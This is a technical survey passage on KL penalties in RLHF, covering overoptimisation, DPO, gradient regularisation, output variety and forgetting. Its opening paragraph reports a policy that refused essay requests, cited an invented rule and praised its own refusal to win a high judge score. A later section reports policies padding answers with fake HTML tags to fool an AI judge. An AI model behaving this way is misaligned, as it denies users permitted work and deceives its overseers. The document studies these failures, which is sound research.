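In the same project, the design failed when the small judges reasoned before scoring. The gold score kept rising to the end of training, but when the researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's responses, they found that all of them used the same trick. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, for example, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal, and the gold judge gave this a 9. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not help. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of quality when a policy can fool the gold judge as easily as the proxy. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have kept the policy from finding the trick.

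### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, they compute

z = β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ]

and minimise a function of z that rewards a wide enough gap. DPO uses −log σ(z). Two relatives, IPO and SLiC, use (z − 1)² and max(0, 1 − z). The formula comes from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so one might hope that the penalty's protection comes with it.

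Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, many runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

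Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the RL curve, so the data confirm that win rates rise and then fall but don't establish the exact shape. GPT-4 is also a less exact substitute for the true reward than a gold model that labels the training data. People chose the preferred summaries in this training data, so part of the fall may reflect disagreement between them and GPT-4.

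A small example from the paper shows why the built-in penalty can fail. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain one comparison in which A beats B, one in which B beats A, and none with C. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to C and divides the rest evenly between A and B, although their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.41 and nearly 1.10 nats. The full penalised objective would distinguish between the two policies, but DPO's loss is computed only on recorded pairs, and real datasets leave out nearly all possible responses.

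### Runs in which the penalty helped

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result for the KL penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although they wanted to replace the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models with a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

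Their first comparison used AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano served as the gold standard. It chose between pairs of responses to provide training data for the reward model, and later judged the trained policies' responses against reference responses. The table gives the policies' win rates. The last two rows are alternatives to the usual penalty, explained below.

| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
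|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RL, KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| RL, gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 points at every model size. For the 1.5B model, the team ran the whole pipeline twice more with new supervised and reward models. The penalised policies' win rates ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three runs, so results varied more between runs than between methods. Gradient regularisation still beat the penalty in all three runs, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Its much larger lead at 3B comes from a single run.

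The other comparison used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so true accuracy is easy to measure. In some runs, a program checked the final answer. In others, the proxy reward came from an AI judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was given the correct answer and rated the response from 1 to 5. Both versions also gave points for following a set format.

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
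|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained with the AI judge and no KL penalty, the 1.5B model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Policies trained this way learned to fill their answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rated highly. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage at 1.5B. At 0.5B, it improved the result by only 3.5 points, about as much as results varied between random seeds.

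With the program as the reward, there was little to exploit, and the penalty didn't help. It lowered the 0.5B model's score by 8 points, far more than the spread between seeds. This drop must have come from training that was slower or stopped short of the best penalised policy, because that policy would solve almost every training problem that the starting model could ever solve. A correct answer earned a reward of 2 and β was 0.05, so the formula for the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by e⁴⁰. A smaller β might have reduced the drop, but the team used the value from AlpacaFarm and didn't tune it for GSM8K.

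Formatting may also count as a weak proxy here. It was worth up to 3 points, according to the paper, more than the answer itself. The unregularised 0.5B policy scored higher on format but lower on accuracy than the one with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking, although both parts of the reward worked as written.

### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation leaves the policy free to move far from its starting point. It relies on the idea that hacked rewards tend to be narrow spikes, where a slight change to the policy makes the reward drop sharply. Training maximises the average proxy reward J minus a multiple of the squared length of its gradient:

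J(φ) − (γ/2) ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the model's weights and γ sets the strength.

The extra term still affects training near a peak, even though the gradient is zero at the exact top, because training uses random samples and so keeps moving around the peak. At a small distance from the top, the gradient is proportional to the peak's curvature, so the extra term penalizes a peak with ten times the curvature a hundred times as much. This steers training toward broad peaks.

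Computing the gradient of a gradient exactly is expensive for a large model, so the team used an approximation. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Sample responses, score them, and compute the ordinary gradient g₁ of the loss (the negative of the reward).
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that makes the loss worse, to φ + εg₁, with ε = 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights, using the same responses and scores, and call it g₂.
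4. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁).

The more sharply the landscape curves, the more g₁ and g₂ differ and the larger the correction is. Where the landscape is flat, they are nearly equal and the step is an ordinary one. The GSM8K experiments used γ = 0.001, the same value as ε, so γ/ε = 1 and the update is g₂, apart from some clipping. This means the model learns from the gradient at a slightly worse version of itself. In one experiment, the extra computation raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

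The theoretical case goes from flatness to accuracy. Suppose the true reward changes slowly, so that two responses within a distance δ of each other differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy scores them more than K apart, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the proxy's average loss on the policy's responses then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

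2 [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² P,

where P is the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form such a pair. With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, each percentage point of P adds at least 0.0013 to the loss. Flat peaks limit P, and so limit this source of error.

The part of the proof that links flat peaks to a small P assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a bell-shaped distribution around one of them. Text is discrete, and in arithmetic, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The experiments provide better support. In a GSM8K run without regularisation, the gradient grew as reward hacking began. In a summarisation task, strong regularisation made the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses than it had been at the start.

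The method does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a broad region, as the team acknowledges. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred copied sentences, which is probably an error of this kind. Copying more or fewer words would change the reward only gradually, so the reward could have a wide, flat peak around a policy that copies.

### Reference resets

Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy. The policy trains for a fixed number of steps, usually 200 in these experiments, with a penalty for diverging from the reference. The current policy then becomes the new reference, which resets the penalty to zero, and training continues.

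If every round reached its optimum, this would be a roundabout way of lowering β. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

which is the best policy for a penalty of β/k towards the original reference. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should match one long run at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The two procedures reached roughly the same proxy reward, as the formula predicts, but resets gave a clearly higher gold reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed β did as well. Lowering β on the equivalent schedule while keeping the original reference also helped, but less than resets did. The researchers explain that the gradient shrinks late in each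 round, after the reward has levelled off, so the policy settles in a flat region before the next round begins.

On the same task, resets made no difference to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (82.0% against 82.5%), and on AlpacaFarm they did worse than the ordinary penalty at 3B. Where resets did help, the gain is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the KL penalty, that staying close to the starting model keeps the reward model accurate. A policy trained with resets can move any distance from the starting model over several rounds, yet some of these policies had better gold scores than any that stayed tied to it.

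### Why the results differ

Gao and colleagues compared gold reward at equal KL, while Ackermann and colleagues compared the results each method reached. A penalty that only acts as early stopping can look very good in the second comparison if the unpenalised run goes on too long. This probably explains part of the 1.9% on GSM8K. With the AI judge and no regularisation, the 0.5B model's true accuracy peaked early in training and then fell, and the larger model may have done the same.

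Early stopping is a weaker explanation for AlpacaFarm, because the team also stopped those runs early, based on their win rates during training. If gold reward depended only on KL, the unpenalised runs should have done about as well as the penalised ones, but they were 4 to 9 points behind. Imperfect stopping could account for some of that gap, because an unpenalised policy drifts quickly. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a run stopped at twice the ideal number of steps has about four times the ideal KL and has lost 39% of its gain. The team also tried several values of β (only two at 3B) and kept the best, which gave the penalised method more chances to do well. Even so, early stopping may not explain the whole gap.

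The runs without a penalty in the two projects also differed in what else limited the policy. Gao and colleagues used PPO with clipping. Ackermann and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, which makes clipping inactive, so only the learning rate limited their unpenalised policies. Liu and colleagues, who saw no benefit from the penalty, took several steps per batch with a clipped objective. These results are consistent with the idea that an explicit penalty matters more when nothing else slows the policy, but three projects with different models and rewards can't establish it.

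The proxies differed as well. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the gold model's own labels, and the result was a gradual divergence. Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics judge was a small general-purpose model with no training for the job, and the same strange formatting fooled it on problem after problem. Such formatting is rare under the starting model, which makes it a good target for a KL penalty. (None of these experiments tested the extreme case in the heavy-tail theorem, where a tiny change in KL buys an enormous reward.)

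An experiment small enough to compute exactly suggests when staying close to the starting model helps. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Because both answers earn the same reward, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty keeps the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted for each problem. In the starting model, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong.

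When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the share of these answers to 2.5%. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where an answer was rejected also made it less likely on the one where it was accepted. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back to the starting model's level and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, no training signal counted against it, and at a higher learning rate the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points. A penalty is useful in that case because it pulls the model back towards its starting point. The brackets and tags that fooled the AI judge also seem to be errors that are accepted on many problems, which may be why the penalty helped there, but nobody has measured this in a full-sized language model.

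In all these experiments the penalty leaves the proxy's errors in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and recommends correcting the reward itself. One way is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their RL curve. If a run covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the gold reward ends β_c d log k higher than it would with a single reward model. In the invented example with its peak at 55 nats, four stages would add 2.0 standard deviations to a gain of 1.5. The estimate assumes that the fitted constants stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

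## Experiments on the variety of outputs

As GX-Chen and colleagues showed, even the best policy under the KL penalty can be narrow, and training can end far from it. Researchers therefore have to measure how much variety real runs lose and how much the penalty preserves, and the results depend a good deal on what they measure.

### Ways of measuring variety

Entropy is calculated directly from the policy's token probabilities. If a policy gives two tokens equal probability, the entropy at that point is 0.69 nats. If it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats. Tracking the average over a response takes little compute during training, but the average doesn't distinguish differences in wording, such as "so" or "thus", from differences in substance, such as two different proofs.

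Other measures count distinct word sequences. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares pairs of correct answers to the same question. If A and B are the sets of two-word sequences in the two answers, their distance is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For example, "the sum is twelve" and "so the sum is 12" together contain five different two-word sequences and share two of them, so their distance is 0.6, even though they mean the same thing. To compare meanings, researchers use a second model. It can turn each response into a vector, with similar content giving nearby vectors, or it can judge whether one response contradicts another.

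For problems with a checkable answer, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose one policy solves every problem with probability 0.3, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second is better at one attempt (50% against 30%), but at ten attempts it still scores 50% and the first scores 97%. Pass@k can therefore show that a policy no longer solves some problems, but not whether its successful attempts differ from one another. It also means little on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

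Variety in wording or meaning can be measured across several responses to one prompt, or across single responses to many prompts. A policy that has memorised one good answer to each question gives the same response whenever a prompt is repeated, but its responses to different prompts still vary widely. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the most heavily optimised summaries shared odd phrases and so lost variety across prompts. Ziegler and colleagues' policy trained without a KL penalty lost both kinds of variety.

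### Test questions at three penalty strengths

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write questions that provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. Both models were based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The reward rose with a classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. RL started from a version of Gopher they had fine-tuned on questions that had already drawn offensive replies, and this version also served as the reference policy.

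The team minimised α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the RL loss, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward was α/(1 − α), or 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43 at the three settings. The table also includes questions written by paid human adversaries. Self-BLEU measures how closely a question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 others, so a higher value means less variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences | Entropy of three-word sequences |
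|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no fine-tuning | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

At α = 0.4, RL produced questions almost as varied as the supervised model's, and they were about as varied and effective as the human-written ones. Lowering α to 0.3, which cut the penalty's relative weight by about a third, tripled the rate of offensive replies, but the policy then wrote variations on a single question. 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The questions were still fluent, and the classifier probably classified most of the replies correctly, so the narrowing can be explained without gibberish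 or a reward error.

This is good evidence that the penalty can preserve variety. The result can also be very sensitive to β, since most of the loss of variety occurred between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35. However, all the questions came from one prompt, and the reward strongly favoured any trick that worked.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and their colleagues released a study of two more ordinary tasks, summarising text and following instructions. They compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on two base models, and measured variety by distinct word sequences, similarity of content and logical agreement, both per prompt and across prompts. RLHF produced less varied output than supervised fine-tuning. Their slides illustrate the difference with requests for help. The supervised model's versions begin in six different ways, including "Could you help" and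 "I'd love some", while the RLHF model's versions repeat "Please help" and "Please assist me".

Raising β reduced performance, as expected, but it also reduced variety per prompt further instead of restoring it. The objective does not easily explain this drop in variety, because the optimal policy under the penalty approaches the more varied supervised model as β grows. The drop may therefore result from the training dynamics.

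Other projects found the expected trade-off. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised β from 0.05 to 0.075 when training Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, which increased diversity but lowered alignment performance. Raising the sampling temperature during training, which makes unlikely tokens more common, affected diversity less than raising β did. The paper's method, which adds a reward for novelty, gave more varied output than standard RLHF at the same β without lowering quality.

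*SuperHF* (2023) replaces RL with repeated supervised fine-tuning on responses that a reward model scores highly, but it keeps the KL penalty. In two runs that differed only in the penalty coefficient β, LLaMA gave very similar completions after training with β = 0. With β = 0.35, its completions were almost as varied as before training, and its reward was slightly lower. Together with the red-teaming results, this makes it likely that a strong enough penalty usually preserves variety, though the exception shows that it doesn't always.

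Other training steps also narrow a model. The forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* argues that there is no strong reason to expect RLHF to narrow a model more than other fine-tuning does, although it accepts that heavily optimised policies have low entropy. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a controlled pipeline and found that the supervised and reward-based steps affect token-level and whole-output variety differently. A model can therefore look more or less collapsed after RL depending on which kind of variety one measures.

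Supervised training alone can do a lot of damage if it goes on too long. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three stages of supervised training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Between the moderate and the excessive stage, average token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. The model's score at one attempt rose slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but its score over several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%. If such a model then becomes the reference policy for RL, the KL penalty holds the policy near a distribution that has already lost much of its variety. (The least-trained model had the highest entropy of the three, 0.281, but solved only 23.4% over several attempts. Much of its variety was presumably among wrong answers.)

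### Forward and reverse KL in a reasoning model

In mathematical reasoning, a program can check the final answer, so the reward has few errors to exploit. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, peaked and then fell. They call this over-optimisation, but it differs from overoptimisation of a reward model because the checker applies the same standard to the training and AIME problems. The policy was learning habits that worked on the training problems but did not carry over to new ones.

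The team resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference policy, with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With β from 0.001 to 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1, it stayed stable but hardly improved. Two ways of estimating the KL gave the same pattern. Performance deteriorated quickly when the original base model was the reference policy.

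Huang and colleagues measured KL in both directions after 100 steps. Reverse KL, which the penalty targets, was much lower in runs with a larger β. Forward KL, which is more sensitive to outputs the policy has dropped, fell much more slowly as β increased. They concluded that the policy had dropped valid solutions and settled on a few shortcuts.

The measurement fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because forward KL also rises when training removes the reference policy's wrong answers, as it is supposed to. Suppose the reference policy is right 40% of the time, and training raises this to 99.9% while keeping the correct solutions in their original proportions. Reverse KL is then 0.91 nats and forward KL is 3.47 nats, although no correct solution has been lost. Computing forward KL over correct answers alone would be a better test.

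The remedy samples up to four responses per problem from the reference policy and puts a correct one, the anchor sample, into the group of 16 from which the policy learns. The policy therefore keeps training on solutions it used to find. Anchors alone were enough to stop the decline, which is more direct evidence that lost solutions caused it. They add about 25% to the compute used to generate responses.

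A second change lets the policy improve further. Wherever the clipped objective uses the policy's probability π, the method substitutes the mixture

απ + (1 − α)π_ref,

with α = 0.9375 for this model. (This α is unrelated to the one in the red-teaming experiment.) The substitution raises the upper limit on a token's new probability from (1 + ε)π_old to

(1 + ε)π_old + ε(1 − α)π_ref/α.

For example, a token's probability may have fallen to 0.01 while the reference policy still gives it 0.5. With ε = 0.28, ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases beyond 0.013, while the new limit is 0.022. If the token leads to a correct answer, its probability can recover more quickly. Without anchors, this change raised peak accuracy but did not prevent the later fall.

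The next table gives average scores over three sets of competition problems. The first row for each model is the best checkpoint before accuracy declined, and the second is the result of training further from that checkpoint with both changes.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 60.5% |
| Continued with ARMOR | 45.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% | 70.6% |
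| Continued with ARMOR | 54.3% | 72.2% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points and pass@16 by less than 2. The method therefore seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without narrowing the range of those problems or widening it much. With a second RL algorithm, QAE, accuracy rose by only 1.7 points and pass@16 hardly at all. The team chose all checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which inflates the results on that test, but accuracy also rose on the other two test sets.

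### Losing whole methods of solution

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, by Qiyuan Huang, Tianshi Xu and Meng Li, examines the variety of solution methods. It groups responses by how training on one affects another. Let U_i be the gradient of response i's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. If the dot product U_i · U_j is positive, a small update that makes response j more likely also makes response i more likely. The paper assigns responses to the same strategy if they reinforce each other in this way and react almost identically to updates on all the other responses.

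To test whether such groups are meaningful to people, the team had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the methods in correct MATH-500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pairs of solutions with the same method reinforced each other much more than pairs with different methods, which were weakly or negatively linked. Training a model on one method can therefore make another less likely, even when both give the right answer.

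The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning with several algorithms, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Accuracy often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, which is a training breakdown. The paper attributes it to policy collapse: training concentrates on one strategy per problem until the model has too few left to solve a varied set of problems. Before the drop, the gradients of different responses to the same problem became increasingly aligned. The team turned this into a warning signal,

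‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²,

where v_i is the gradient of response i's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores. The signal is about 1 when the responses are unrelated and equals the number of responses when their gradients are identical. It crossed the alarm level of 1.013 well before accuracy fell.

The explanation of why a KL penalty fails applies the formula for the best penalised policy to strategies in place of single responses. If the best strategy has a share ν under the reference policy, it takes at least 1 − ε of the probability once the reward gap to the next best, divided by β, reaches

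ln[ (1 − ν)(1 − ε) / (νε) ].

Raising a strategy's share from 25% to 99% takes a gap in average reward of 5.7β, which is 0.0057 at β = 0.001 and 0.57 at β = 0.1. Even though every correct answer earns the same reward, a gap can arise because one method leads to a correct answer slightly more often than another. The paper proves similar limits for forward KL and for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The theorem shows only that any fixed penalty can fail, so a strong one may still work.

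The wider theory, which derives breakdown from a contradiction between two theorems, is less convincing. In one theorem, the policy concentrates on a single strategy within a certain number of steps, but the proof of the other treats the policy as nearly unchanged over the same period. Part of the contradiction may therefore come from the approximations rather than the model's behaviour.

In Mesh Learning, the proposed remedy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of different methods for each problem before training, without any calculations. The policy then attempts the problem with each description in turn. A new penalty measures how unevenly the correct responses for each method have gained log-probability since the start of training. It is the KL divergence from an equal split to the softmax of those gains. With two methods, the penalty before weighting is 0.43 if one has gained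 2 nats and the other nothing, and zero if both have gained 2 nats. The usual KL penalty would discourage the second change too, although both methods have improved.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 13.3% | 21.6% | 62.5% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% |
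| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

For Qwen3-4B, the KL penalty made no difference on either AIME test and only a small one on MATH-500. It clearly helped only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 1.8 points. Mesh Learning beat every baseline on all four tests for both models. The method descriptions alone brought little or no improvement, so the balancing penalty seems essential. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact gains there are uncertain. But at 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning's lead for Qwen3-4B grew to 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025, which is strong evidence that the other methods had lost solutions that Mesh Learning kept.

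### Whether lost variety is a harm

Training is meant to reduce the variety of a model's outputs somewhat, since a model that stops giving wrong answers has become less varied. Kirk, Mediratta and their colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety but generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, and that its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data.

Variety of wording may be the least important kind. After Mesh Learning, a model answered a question about a geometric sequence ten times, using one method in three answers and another in seven. Answers that used the same method were more than 95% alike. A count of distinct word sequences would make this policy look badly collapsed, even though it had kept both methods. The paper also acknowledges that concentrating on one strategy need not cause a breakdown on GPQA, where each question has only four possible answers.

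Other uses need varied outputs. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that losing variety cripples creative writing because outputs start to sound alike, and it cites models that refuse to write unrhymed poems. Variety also matters when a policy writes questions to test a chatbot. A policy that asks about invisibility four times out of five will keep finding the same weakness and miss others. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture of methods, some for coverage and some for imitating a determined adversary.

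A policy also needs varied responses to keep learning during RL. Under GRPO, a prompt provides no learning signal if all the responses to it earn the same reward. A policy that always makes the same mistake on a problem therefore gets no signal to correct it.

There is evidence that models can keep more variety than they do under standard RLHF without losing quality. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, its main method beat RLHF on both diversity and quality in every setting tested. A version that kept a KL term also increased diversity in every setting, but its quality was slightly lower than RLHF's on Llama models. Such comparisons are most informative when they measure variety only among good answers, as *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves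 Post-RL Generalization* does by first discarding incorrect ones. This is easy in mathematics, but for essays and advice someone must judge which answers are good, and if a reward model is the judge, its errors may affect the measure of variety.

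## Experiments on the loss of earlier capabilities

InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's abilities even though its training included a KL penalty, and raising β a hundredfold did not fully restore them. Later experiments investigated what causes such losses by comparing RL to supervised fine-tuning, and RL with the penalty to RL without it.

### How training on one prompt changes the response to another

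A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes responses to other prompts. For example, an invented model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, that both start at zero. On the training prompt, the log-odds of the rewarded answer are w₁ + w₂, so the model initially gives that answer 50% of the time. On an earlier task that is not in the training set, the log-odds of a wrong answer are 3w₁ − 2, so the initial error rate is 12%. The gradient on the training prompt raises both weights equally. When both reach 1, the model gives the rewarded answer 88% of the time, but its error rate on the earlier task has risen to 73%.

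A KL penalty computed on the training prompt measures 0.33 nats of drift but does not include the 1.0 nats of drift on the earlier task. It can still protect the earlier task indirectly, by limiting how much the model learns of the new one. If the penalty were strong enough to halve the movement of the weights, the error rate on the earlier task would rise only to 38%, but the rewarded answer would appear only 73% of the time.

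A guarantee for the earlier task requires measuring KL on the earlier task's own prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that if scores range from 0 to 1, then

drop in average score ≤ √(KL/2),

where KL is the forward KL of whole responses, averaged over the earlier prompts. *TMS* (2026) contains a similar bound for reverse KL. At 0.02 nats the score can fall by at most 10 points, but at 2 nats the bound permits a fall from 100% to zero, so it is useful only when drift is very small.

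Luo and colleagues also took models that answer questions about images and trained them on five tasks in turn, from medical textbooks to financial charts. Models trained with RL got worse at earlier tasks, and GRPO's usual KL penalty slowed learning of the new task without reducing this forgetting. They chose recently published datasets because older ones may have been in the pretraining data, which could make forgetting look milder than it is.

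### RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

Other researchers have found that RL causes little forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used β = 0 and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised runs used correct solutions written by stronger models. The researchers measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, covering skills such as common sense and programming.

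A model can forget less because it has learned less, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best earlier-task scores that each method reached at a given accuracy on the new task. RL improved accuracy on the new tasks with almost no loss on the earlier ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by forgetting a lot, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in earlier-task scores. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did not improve this trade-off for supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions.

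The same pattern appeared when the team taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) likewise reports little forgetting when such models are trained with RL on one task after another.

None of Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs used a KL penalty, so the penalty can't be what limited forgetting. The team looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method, and tested changes in the model's weights, internal activations and outputs. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task.

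### The toy task and the oracle test

Most of the evidence for this relationship comes from a toy task that the team could train to convergence thousands of times. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must give any label with the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct, so many policies can be perfect, just as a mathematics problem can have many correct solutions. The team first trained the network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then trained it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

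The supervised runs used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. They forgot more than the RL runs, but both fell on the same curve when the team plotted forgetting against forward KL. A quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%, and the team attributes the lower figure partly to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

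The usual penalty limits reverse KL instead. The difference hardly matters in the toy task, because reverse KL had an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of change in the weights. It may matter more in language models, because raising β in the ARMOR experiments on mathematical reasoning reduced reverse KL much more than forward KL.

If KL governs forgetting, supervised training on suitably chosen labels should cause even less forgetting than RL. To test this, the team calculated an "oracle" distribution for each picture, which is the always-correct distribution closest to the starting network's own. Suppose any even label is correct for a picture of a 4, and the starting network labels it as 0 with probability 0.3, as another even digit with probability 0.3, and as an odd digit with probability 0.4. The oracle removes the odd labels and scales up the rest, so 0 gets a probability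 of 0.5. Its reverse KL from the starting network is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. Always answering 0 is just as accurate but has a reverse KL of 1.20 nats. As predicted, networks trained on labels drawn from the oracle forgot less than those trained by RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as much forgetting as RL itself. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on the distribution that training reaches, and RL is one way to reach a good one.

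The oracle is the same as Dymetman's filtered model, which the best penalised policy approaches as β goes to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to this model without any penalty. But the proof treats each update as a nearly complete refit to the policy's correct samples, and it assumes a family of policies that neural networks do not generally form. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, many small updates instead lead to a policy in which the more common correct answer displaces the rarer one.

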